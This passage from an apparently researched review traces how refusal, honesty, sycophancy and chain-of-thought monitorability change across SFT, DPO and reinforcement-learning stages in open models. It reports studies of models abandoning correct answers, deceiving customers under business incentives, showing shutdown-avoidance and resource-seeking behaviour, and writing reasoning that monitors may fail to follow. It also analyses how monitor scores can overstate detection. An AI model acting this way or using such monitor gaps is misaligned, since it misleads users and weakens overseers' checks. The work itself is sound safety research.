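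OLMo 3's changes at DPO are therefore about as large as the effect of flipping Qwen3's reasoning switch, or smaller when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge. The 22-to-36-point drop during SFT is far larger than any change the switch made to the unsafe rate. The gap between the finished Think and Instruct models is also within the range of the switch's effects, so reasoning before the answer could account for much of it. However, the switch may affect OLMo 3 differently than it affects Qwen3.

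### Why SFT can install refusal quickly

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, works out how one refusal example acts on a model's internal activations. Let h be the activation from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The output layer gives each possible token k a score, the product of h with a vector w_k, and turns the scores into probabilities p_k. If the refusal in the training data begins with token r, SFT lowers −log p_r, and the gradient with respect to h is

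$$g=-w_r+\sum_k p_k w_k$$

Training moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes h towards the vector for the refusal token and away from the tokens the model currently expects. (A real step changes the weights, so h follows this push only approximately.)

Refusals tend to begin with similar words, often "I'm sorry" or "I can't". The vector w_r is therefore the same whether the request is about poison or fraud, and training examples on unrelated topics push the model in a shared direction. As a result, a fairly small number of examples can change how a model responds to harmful requests in general.

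Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads over. For the opening tokens, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, the change in activations after one gradient step on refusals of 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

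The push also weakens as the model learns. Its size on the refusal token's score is 1 − p_r, which is almost 1 when the model hardly ever refuses and close to 0 when it nearly always does. Suppose a model can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and each step widens the gap between their scores by 0.1 × (1 − p_r). If the probability of refusing starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after about 56 steps and 90% after about 160, but takes nearly 1,100 steps to reach 99%. This toy model predicts that most of the visible change in a long SFT stage would come very near the start. It leaves out learning-rate warmup, which would delay the change.

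SFT makes a model refuse harmful requests only if its data include refusals. Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion weights, on 291,223 general instruction examples. The model then refused only about 1 to 3% of 218 held-out harmful requests. A further round of SFT, with 1,539 refusals mixed into examples of helpful answers, raised this to 97.2%. A developer who records only when SFT began therefore leaves out the most important detail, which is whether the data included refusals.

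Refusals can be a small part of the SFT mixture. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the make-up of OLMo 3's post-training data, reports that CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million examples.

The share of general data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. When general data made up only about a tenth of Manacá's safety training, one version refused every harmful request in a small test but also refused half of the harmless ones. Raising the general share to nearly half and adding more examples of helpful answers reduced wrongful refusals to 11.8%. A sudden rise in refusal at SFT can therefore include many wrongful refusals.

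### How DPO can erode refusal

In its standard form, without OLMo 3's division by answer length, DPO compares the preferred answer y⁺ with the rejected one y⁻ through the difference

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The loss is −log σ(βm), averaged over the pairs. The difference m is zero at the start and grows as training makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. Each pair pulls on m with strength

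$$\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta m)\bigr)$$

This is β/2 at the start and shrinks as m grows, so DPO also makes many of its changes to the model early, unless its own learning-rate warmup delays them.

The loss compares the model with the reference copy only on the answers in the training pairs. If the pairs contain few harmful requests, nothing in the loss directly preserves the refusals the model learned in SFT. Pairs that reward full and helpful answers make openings like "Sure" or "Here is" more likely, and this may carry over to harmful requests because the same weights produce the opening of every answer. If some of the rejected answers are needless refusals of harmless questions, the loss explicitly makes refusal phrases less likely.

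Lu and colleagues saw this erosion in OLMo 2 1B. Its size depended on both the learning rate and the late pretraining data. When they lowered the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, refusal fell less in both the web-text and safety-text branches.

Learning rates may also help explain why OLMo 3 changes so much more in SFT than afterwards. In *WildTrace* (2026), a separate team retrained OLMo 3 7B on the public Instruct data, using a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and reinforcement learning. A rate eighty times smaller makes the later stages much less able to undo what SFT taught. But the objectives also differ, so the changes in behaviour are not necessarily eighty times smaller.

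OLMo 3's preference data include some safety prompts, but the unsafe rate still rose. CoCoNot supplies 2,203 of the roughly 150,000 pairs that *Alignment Pretraining* lists. Either there were too few safety pairs or they didn't teach the model much about when to refuse. Testing this would require a second DPO run with more safety pairs.

### When preference pairs teach refusal

DPO can instead strengthen refusal if the preferred responses in the pairs are refusals of harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran SFT and then DPO on Apertus and several other models. Their SFT data combined refusals, answers to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and general instructions, and they sampled the DPO pairs from each fine-tuned model. They ran this safety training themselves, both on the Apertus base model and on assistants that had already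 finished their official training.

They tested the models on harmful requests in dozens of languages. In the table, "harmful" is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, and "harmless" is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, so lower is better for both.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, base | Harmful, Aya prompts | 12.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
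| Apertus 8B, assistant | Harmful, HarmBench | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus 8B, assistant | Harmless | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B, assistant | Harmful, HarmBench | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, assistant | Harmless | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | Harmful, HarmBench | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | Harmless | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The largest fall in unsafe answers again came at SFT. DPO then reduced unsafe answers a little further for Apertus and OLMo 3 and left Llama about the same. More usefully, it cut refusals of harmless requests in every row. But on OR-Bench, another set of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose after DPO for OLMo 3 and for the Apertus base model.

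Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found a larger benefit from preference training. They trained the same base models separately with SFT and with ORPO, another method that learns from pairs of answers. On 420 harmful prompts, some of them disguised, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 65.5% of the time as a base model, 34.3% after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. The corresponding rates for Gemma 2 9B were 72.1%, 31.0% and 0.0%.

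However, SFT and ORPO used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Four fifths of the 20,000 SFT prompts were ordinary instructions, while the 11,179 ORPO prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. More safety data could explain much of ORPO's advantage. Together, the experiments give little reason to expect preference training to always move refusal in the same direction.

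### Perfect training scores without refusals

DPO can also succeed by its own measure without changing anything a user would see. Menezes and colleagues tried it three times on Manacá before turning to safety SFT, and it failed each time. In the most instructive attempt, they trained an earlier version of the model on preference pairs it had generated itself, each containing a refusal and a harmful answer.

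After 153 steps, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, and the average margin βm had reached 1.03. Yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests and none of four requests from its training set.

This is possible because the margins are calculated from the probabilities of whole answers. The refusals' part of the margin was 0.85, which at β = 0.1 means the refusals had become about 5,000 times more likely than under the reference model. The harmful answers had become about a sixth as likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the 5,000-fold rise could come entirely from 38 later tokens that each became 25% more likely, while the opening "I can't" stayed as rare as before. The model would then be very good at finishing a refusal but would almost never start one.

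Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that the training margin compares two given answers, while the first freely chosen token largely determines how the model behaves. A developer who watched only the training curves would have recorded a large change in refusal during DPO when there was none. The developer could also miss a real change if a small shift in the first token changed the model's behaviour without much effect on the margin.

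### The refusal direction across stages

Some researchers have looked for the same changes inside the network. They average a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtract:

$$\rho=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is called the refusal direction, ρ. If removing the part of each activation along ρ makes a model stop refusing, its refusals depend on that direction.

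Labunets computed the refusal direction for five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, and removing the direction made almost no difference. Every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. By the end of SFT, the direction was already similar to the finished model's, but removing it reduced refusals far less than it did after DPO and reinforcement learning. So refusals seem to become easier to remove with a single edit after SFT, even though the direction stays roughly the same.

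*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also reports a difference between SFT and later training. Adding the base model's refusal direction to an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B made it refuse 85% of inputs, but the same addition worked less well on the official Instruct version. The paper suggests that DPO may have reduced the Instruct model's internal tendency to refuse.

The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that in all three models they tested, SFT, ORPO and SFT with written safety reasoning each produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions after plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after SFT with safety reasoning.

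These comparisons describe released or finished models and don't identify causes. Labunets points out that the OLMo 2 checkpoints differ in data, objective and training history all at once. Measuring the refusal direction also can't replace a behavioural test, because in OLMo 2 the direction looked nearly the same from SFT onwards even though the effect of removing it changed considerably.

### Inside a stage

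Few researchers have measured refusal at many steps within a training stage. Lu and colleagues tracked it at closely spaced checkpoints during DPO, but they used the curves to compare their branches and didn't test any curve for a jump.

For SFT, the nearest equivalent comes from Labunets, who tracked refusal across the steps of two small fine-tuning runs that trained OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Removing the refusal direction had its largest effect within a narrow range of steps, so refusals could seem much more fragile at one checkpoint than at another a short distance away. Because the model was a finished assistant that could already refuse, the runs can't show how fast refusal first appears in a base model.

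*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) took closely spaced measurements during reinforcement learning, but of instrumental behaviour rather than refusal. It tested OLMo 3 checkpoints on 76 tasks that could draw out behaviour such as seeking resources or avoiding shutdown as a means to some other goal. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% after instruction tuning (SFT) and 38.2% after preference training (DPO). During reinforcement learning, it was still 38.2% at step 50, reached 46.1% at step 200, and had fallen to 11.8% by the end.

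The rise of six tasks within reinforcement learning could easily be chance, but the later fall of 26 tasks is much too large to be. The fall happened some time after step 200, well after the transition into the stage. Someone who had only the stage-end checkpoints would see a drop from 38.2% to 11.8% and might wrongly place it at the start of reinforcement learning. Refusal may not follow the same path, but OLMo 3's unsafe answers, which fell between Think DPO and the finished Think model, could have followed a similar one.

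The missing SFT measurement looks feasible because OLMo 3's base weights and post-training data are public, and *WildTrace* has already rerun all three post-training stages on the Instruct data. A researcher could repeat the SFT stage, save a checkpoint every ten steps for the first few hundred steps and less often after that, and record the refusal rate and the probability that the first token begins a refusal. A second run without the safety examples would show how much of the change comes from learning to refuse and how much from learning to answer in a chat format.

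## Does honesty change at the same handoffs?

Honesty also changes between training stages, but different aspects of it change in different ways. In the models researchers have followed, confidence rises from SFT through reinforcement learning, while willingness to admit uncertainty usually rises and then falls. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can rise sharply during mid-training, SFT or DPO, depending on the model and the test.

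For most aspects of honesty, there is less evidence than for refusal. Stage-by-stage records of calibration and abstention cover only a few models, and nobody seems to have published one for lying. The exception is sycophancy, which has been measured at far more checkpoints than refusal has in any study.

### Four parts of honesty

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The confidence can be stated ("I'm 90% sure") or implied by the probabilities it gives its answers. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

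$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and it is 60% confident on the other 50 and gets 33 right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08. If further training makes it 95% confident on every question without changing any answer, accuracy stays at 73% but the ECE rises to 0.22.

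Abstention means declining to give a definite answer when the model can't know it. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight.

A model lies when it asserts something it has shown it believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests this by putting a model in a situation that encourages a false statement, then asking it about the same fact three times without the pressure. If the neutral answers agree and contradict the statement, the model lied. If they are inconsistent, the model has no belief to contradict. Evasive answers are counted separately. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, including requests to invent statistics and to continue drafts that contain falsehoods.

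Sycophancy includes abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, adopting the user's opinions, and giving excessive validation. These behaviours need separate tests because they can change at different training stages.

### Confidence rises at several stages

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration worsened during post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but only 60% accurate, lowering that confidence would reduce its pretraining loss. Pretraining should therefore remove the mismatch, provided the model can tell in advance how sure it is. SFT minimizes the same kind of loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not.

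To test this, they sampled 50 answers per question and measured the model's confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model. But asking base models to reason step by step also disrupted their calibration on mathematics, even though this did not change their weights.

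Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a more gradual pattern in Tülu 3 8B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 trivia questions and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 95%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
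|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors quadrupled at SFT, but the largest absolute increase came at DPO. These counts are rough. Other tables in the paper give 23 and 38 confident errors for the same base model, and are also inconsistent on whether Meta's own post-training of Llama 3.1 raised or lowered its accuracy.

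Answer length can also distort this measure. In Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens instead of three. The sentences included unimportant words that were hard to predict, which lowered the average probability and made the model seem less confident about its facts.

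The chat template also contributes to the rise in confident errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 such errors, while the official assistant made 637 with the chat template and 108 without it. The template therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase in that model, and for about half in Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the weights, but their Llama 3 8B figures don't support that.

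### Abstention improves, then falls

The main evidence on abstention also comes from Tülu 3. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some about unknown facts and others with false premises or missing essential details. It measured the share of these questions on which each checkpoint correctly withheld a definite answer. SFT and DPO raised this share for most kinds of question, and reinforcement learning then lowered it.

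Questions that lacked necessary context were an exception, with a sharp fall at SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions. If so, SFT taught the model to admit ignorance in some situations and invent missing details in others. Their automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small changes deserve caution.

They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants their developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and their written reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. Both had learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so rewards in their own training can't have directly caused the drop in abstention.

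### Lying is almost unmeasured by stage

MASK scores for the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of one model would be the natural test, but they could change without a change in honesty. When a base model answers inconsistently, MASK counts it as having no belief and so can't record a lie. If SFT makes its answers consistent, its lying rate could rise simply because the test can now detect lies. Training that makes the model more evasive could lower the rate without making it more truthful.

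The closest evidence compares training methods on one finished assistant. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) placed Llama 3.1 8B in conversations where a business had an incentive to mislead a customer, for example about a refund it owed. The model deceived the customer 21% of the time at first, 23–25% after SFT or DPO that favoured the business, and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The 95% interval for the change after SFT that favoured honesty ran from a 19-point fall to a 14-point rise, so the experiment can't show that either kind of training changed how often the model deceived the customer.

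### Sycophancy has no single starting point

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this at each training stage of three open models. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses for two of them.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
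|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Adopting the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Excessive validation and tact | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In the first test, the user disputes a correct answer to a math or medical question with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. In the second, the user describes their views and asks the model to choose between two positions, so a model that ignored those views would score about 50%. The third mostly concerns personal advice.

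DPO never raised a score by more than 7.2 points. SFT produced the big jump in validation, and reinforcement learning produced OLMo 3's largest rise in agreement with opinions. The third model, SmolLM3 3B, shows how widely spaced checkpoints can mislead. On the first test, its score fell from 65.9% as a base model to 24.5% at a mid-training checkpoint, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. Comparing only the base model and the SFT checkpoint would suggest a modest improvement, even though SFT more than doubled the rate.

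Another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect of DPO in OLMo 3 7B. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After an objection such as "That's wrong!", the SFT model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. The questions were easier than Yang's and the objections contained little argument, so the SFT model changed its answer less often than in Yang's experiment, leaving more room for DPO to raise the rate.

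Blank and colleagues also tested the cause. About half of the Instruct version's preference pairs favour a large Qwen 3 model's answers over a small one's, as the Think version's pairs do. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. The data contained no clear examples of sycophantic agreement and only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact. DPO seems to have taught the model general differences between the two Qwen models, including the larger one's tendency to give in, which the pairs never showed directly.

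The effect of DPO depends on the preference pairs. The rate fell slightly at DPO in the official Tülu 3, whose developers built the pairs from many models' answers. When Blank's team repeated that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

### A jump within 2,000 steps

In the most closely spaced measurements, OLMo 3's biggest change comes much earlier. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict presented as its own, then had the user disagree. Capitulation is the probability that the model reverses the verdict after the disagreement, minus the probability that it does so after a neutral remark.

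In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Those steps are about 4% of mid-training and less than 0.1% of the whole run. This is much stronger evidence of an abrupt shift near a transition than any available for refusal. Huang and Cai link the rise to the instruction data introduced at the transition, but the learning rate and batch size changed at the same time.

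The capitulation score may have risen partly because the model learned to keep its verdict when nobody objected. Before mid-training, the model reversed 46% of its verdicts even after the neutral remark, so the score could not have exceeded 0.54. However, a second measure, which compares users who state opposite opinions and does not use the neutral remark, rose over the same interval.

Other models changed at other points in training. Apertus 8B rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints.

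The questions that make a model give in can also change while the average stays stable. For each released model, Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from earlier checkpoints. Pretraining checkpoints helped little. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure. Using a different assistant built on the same base removed only 19%. A developer who finds the weak spots of one checkpoint should therefore look for new ones after the next stage, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

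### More confident, so harder to move

Calibration and sycophancy can interact. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how much a user's suggestion influences it. If the model gives its own answer probability p(a) and the suggested one p(x), its lead is

$$\text{gap}=\log p(a)-\log p(x)$$

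A suggestion shrinks this gap by an amount called the push, and the model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the two probabilities are 60% and 30%, so the gap is 0.69. A push of 1 changes the answer. If post-training makes the probabilities 95% and 3%, the gap is 3.46 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model seems less sycophantic, although the user influences it just as much. If its answer was wrong, a correct suggestion with the same push would also fail to change it.

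Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. Base models already followed the user's opinion to some extent when it came before the question. But when the user merely objected after the model had answered, the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models gave them up more often at every level of confidence. In Tülu 3, SFT caused the highest rate of abandoned answers, and DPO lowered it. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

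System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, mainly compare finished releases, so they may not show which training stage changed a model's honesty. From its base to its final version, Tülu 3 8B became less likely to drop correct answers in Yang's test, much more likely to adopt users' opinions, and about 14 times as likely to make a confident factual error. Comparing only those two versions would show that the first measure improved and the other two worsened, but not which stages caused the changes. Successive commercial releases may also differ in their base model and data, making the cause even harder to find.

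### Do the mechanisms predict jumps or drift?

SFT can encourage fabrication if its answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. For example, if an SFT answer gives the birthplace of an obscure painter, the model cannot work out the place, but training pushes it to name one anyway. Most SFT examples answer directly, so the model could pick up that habit quickly, causing a jump in fabrication near the start of the stage. Memorizing unfamiliar facts takes longer, so any fabrication that depends on it should increase gradually through the stage. None of the stage-by-stage studies separates these two effects.

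Preference training can favour confident or agreeable answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that when a model trains against a reward learned from human preferences, the initial change in agreement depends on the covariance between agreeing and reward. If the model agrees with the user with probability p, this covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}})$$

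The last factor is the difference in average reward between answers that agree and answers that don't. If agreeing answers get more reward on average, each increase in the strength of training raises agreement a little further. Agreement should therefore drift upward, fastest when the model agrees about half the time. DPO also tends to keep shifting the model the same way, because its loss always falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

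When Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained Mistral 7B with DPO on the same preference data, most of the increase in confident errors came long after the handoff. The model made confident errors on 7.25% of questions before this training, 7.32% after one pass through the data, 9.19% after three and 10.82% after eight. The rate then fell to 9.60% after ten. Developers don't usually repeat the data so many times.

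In reinforcement learning, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives guessing a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question: one is a lucky guess, four are wrong and three say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. Relative to that average, the lucky guess gets a learning signal of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as being wrong. If wrong answers lost c points, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1.

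Reinforcement learning should also cause drift, because each step adjusts the model a little. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A measure of its calibration error also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, but that difference is uncertain because the test was a single competition with 30 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise reports that models with stronger reinforcement learning attempted far more factual questions.

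Reinforcement learning may also have few well-calibrated answers to reward. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while SFT calibrated it much better. The base model assigned high probability to its final decision in nearly all sampled answers, so rewarding the correct ones could not teach it to be less sure.

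## Does reasoning become harder to follow when reinforcement learning begins?

Reasoning usually did not become harder to follow when reinforcement learning began, in the few runs that researchers have tested at many steps. A model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) mostly became more useful to a monitor early in reinforcement learning, then levelled off or declined slightly. The well-known exception is a model that began reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. One recent model is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, mainly because it writes less reasoning, but comparing finished models doesn't show which training stage caused the difference.

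### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct does not favour readable reasoning. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and three are correct, two after reasoning in a mixture of Chinese and English and one after reasoning in English alone. All three get the same learning signal of +0.625, so training makes the mixed reasoning more likely too. Reasoning can therefore become more or less legible, depending on which style happens to accompany correct answers.

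For the next model, R1, the developers added an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. This "cold start" used a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. They also rewarded R1 during reinforcement learning for keeping its reasoning in one language, which lowered accuracy slightly. Because they made both changes, comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't show how much the SFT stage contributed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that a cold start followed by RLVR is now common practice.

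Models therefore begin reinforcement learning from different starting points. A model that has been through SFT on readable reasoning already has a habit of reasoning readably, which training may or may not erode, while a base model has to develop its own way of reasoning under a reward that doesn't measure readability. OLMo 3 would allow a closer comparison because its RL-Zero and Think versions share a base model, although their reward prompts differ. A researcher could measure language mixing in both at regular training steps.

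### Legible reasoning that leaves things out

Legible reasoning can still omit information a monitor needs, and monitorability also depends on the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reasoning in French, which doesn't help a monitor that can't understand French, even if it contains all the relevant information.

In a later post, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish reasoning that lacks the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form the monitor can't understand. Only the second is a failure of legibility. They also point out that a monitor doesn't need a complete record. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that knows the answer can still follow the rest. (Harmful content in the written reasoning, which raised the unsafe rates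 of the Qwen3 models, is a separate problem.)

Tests of monitorability can miss a loss of legibility. Guan and colleagues mention earlier reports of reasoning with odd grammar and stray tokens, and argue that their tests would detect these oddities if the oddities hid information the monitor needed. But if a monitor can read both Chinese and English, a model that starts mixing them might keep the same score even though most people would find its reasoning much harder to follow. The studies below mostly use AI monitors to measure monitorability, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well people can follow the reasoning.

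### The monitorability score

The two main studies of monitorability during reinforcement learning use the same basic score:

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. Suppose a hint influences 100 of a model's answers and has no effect on another 400. If the monitor catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 40 of the 400, the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the answers at random scores about 0.25.

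Guan and colleagues chose this score because training changes how often a behaviour occurs, which distorts more familiar measures such as F1. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both positive and negative cases has an F1 of 0.99 if half the cases are positive, but only about 0.66 if 1% are. The product of its two accuracy rates is 0.98 in both situations.

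Tests with hints need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ be the share of answers that match the hint when the hint is present, p₀ the share that match it when the hint is absent, and d the share of matching answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. Then

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \text{TPR}=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{R}\right)$$

R is the minimum share of the matching answers that the hint caused. If p₁ is 80% and p₀ is 20%, R is 0.75, so a monitor that flags 60% of the matching answers has a TPR of 0.8. The TNR in these tests is the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

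That 0.8 is the most favourable reading of the result. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the formula gives an upper bound on how many hint-caused answers the monitor catches, since it assumes that as many flags as possible fell on those answers. They also derive a lower bound:

$$\max\left(0,\frac{d+R-1}{R}\right)$$

In the example, this is 0.47, so the monitor may catch anything from 47% to 80% of the answers the hint caused. The two bounds are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. The score can therefore change during training partly because p₀ changes, even if the monitor has become no better at detecting the hint's influence.

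### Early gains over 800 steps

Xiong and colleagues at Harvard tracked this score through reinforcement learning in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. Both already wrote long reasoning, so the experiment resembles the step from SFT to reinforcement learning.

Each run lasted 800 steps and rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format. The researchers repeated the training with different mixtures of problems. To test the checkpoints, they added hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option B. They then used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether the hint had influenced each answer.

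The table averages the two models' gains on science, code and some general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full mixture without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

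Xiong and colleagues calculated these gains in a way that exaggerates the difference between the two periods. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, while the later gain is measured from that early peak. For example, if a model never changed and was tested every 50 steps with random errors of 0.05, the best of its six early scores would be about 0.06 too high on average. If the later gain were based on the best of the ten remaining scores, it would be only about 0.01, and the model would appear to have improved early and then stalled.

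The same problem affects the concentration measure. For the full mixture, about 63% of the total gain falls in the first 37.5% of the steps, a concentration of 1.7. The unchanging model would score about 2.2, so the ratio alone is not evidence of an early jump.

The early rise is probably still real for most mixtures, because gains of 0.11 to 0.17 are larger than errors of that size would usually produce. The 0.06 gain from science training is not. If improvement had been steady, a gain of 0.15 in the first 300 steps would have been followed by a gain of 0.25 in the next 500, but in most tests the curves rise quickly and then flatten or decline slightly.

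But 300 steps is more than a third of the run. The table can't show whether the gain came in the first 20 steps, as one would expect from an abrupt shift at the transition, or built up over all 300.

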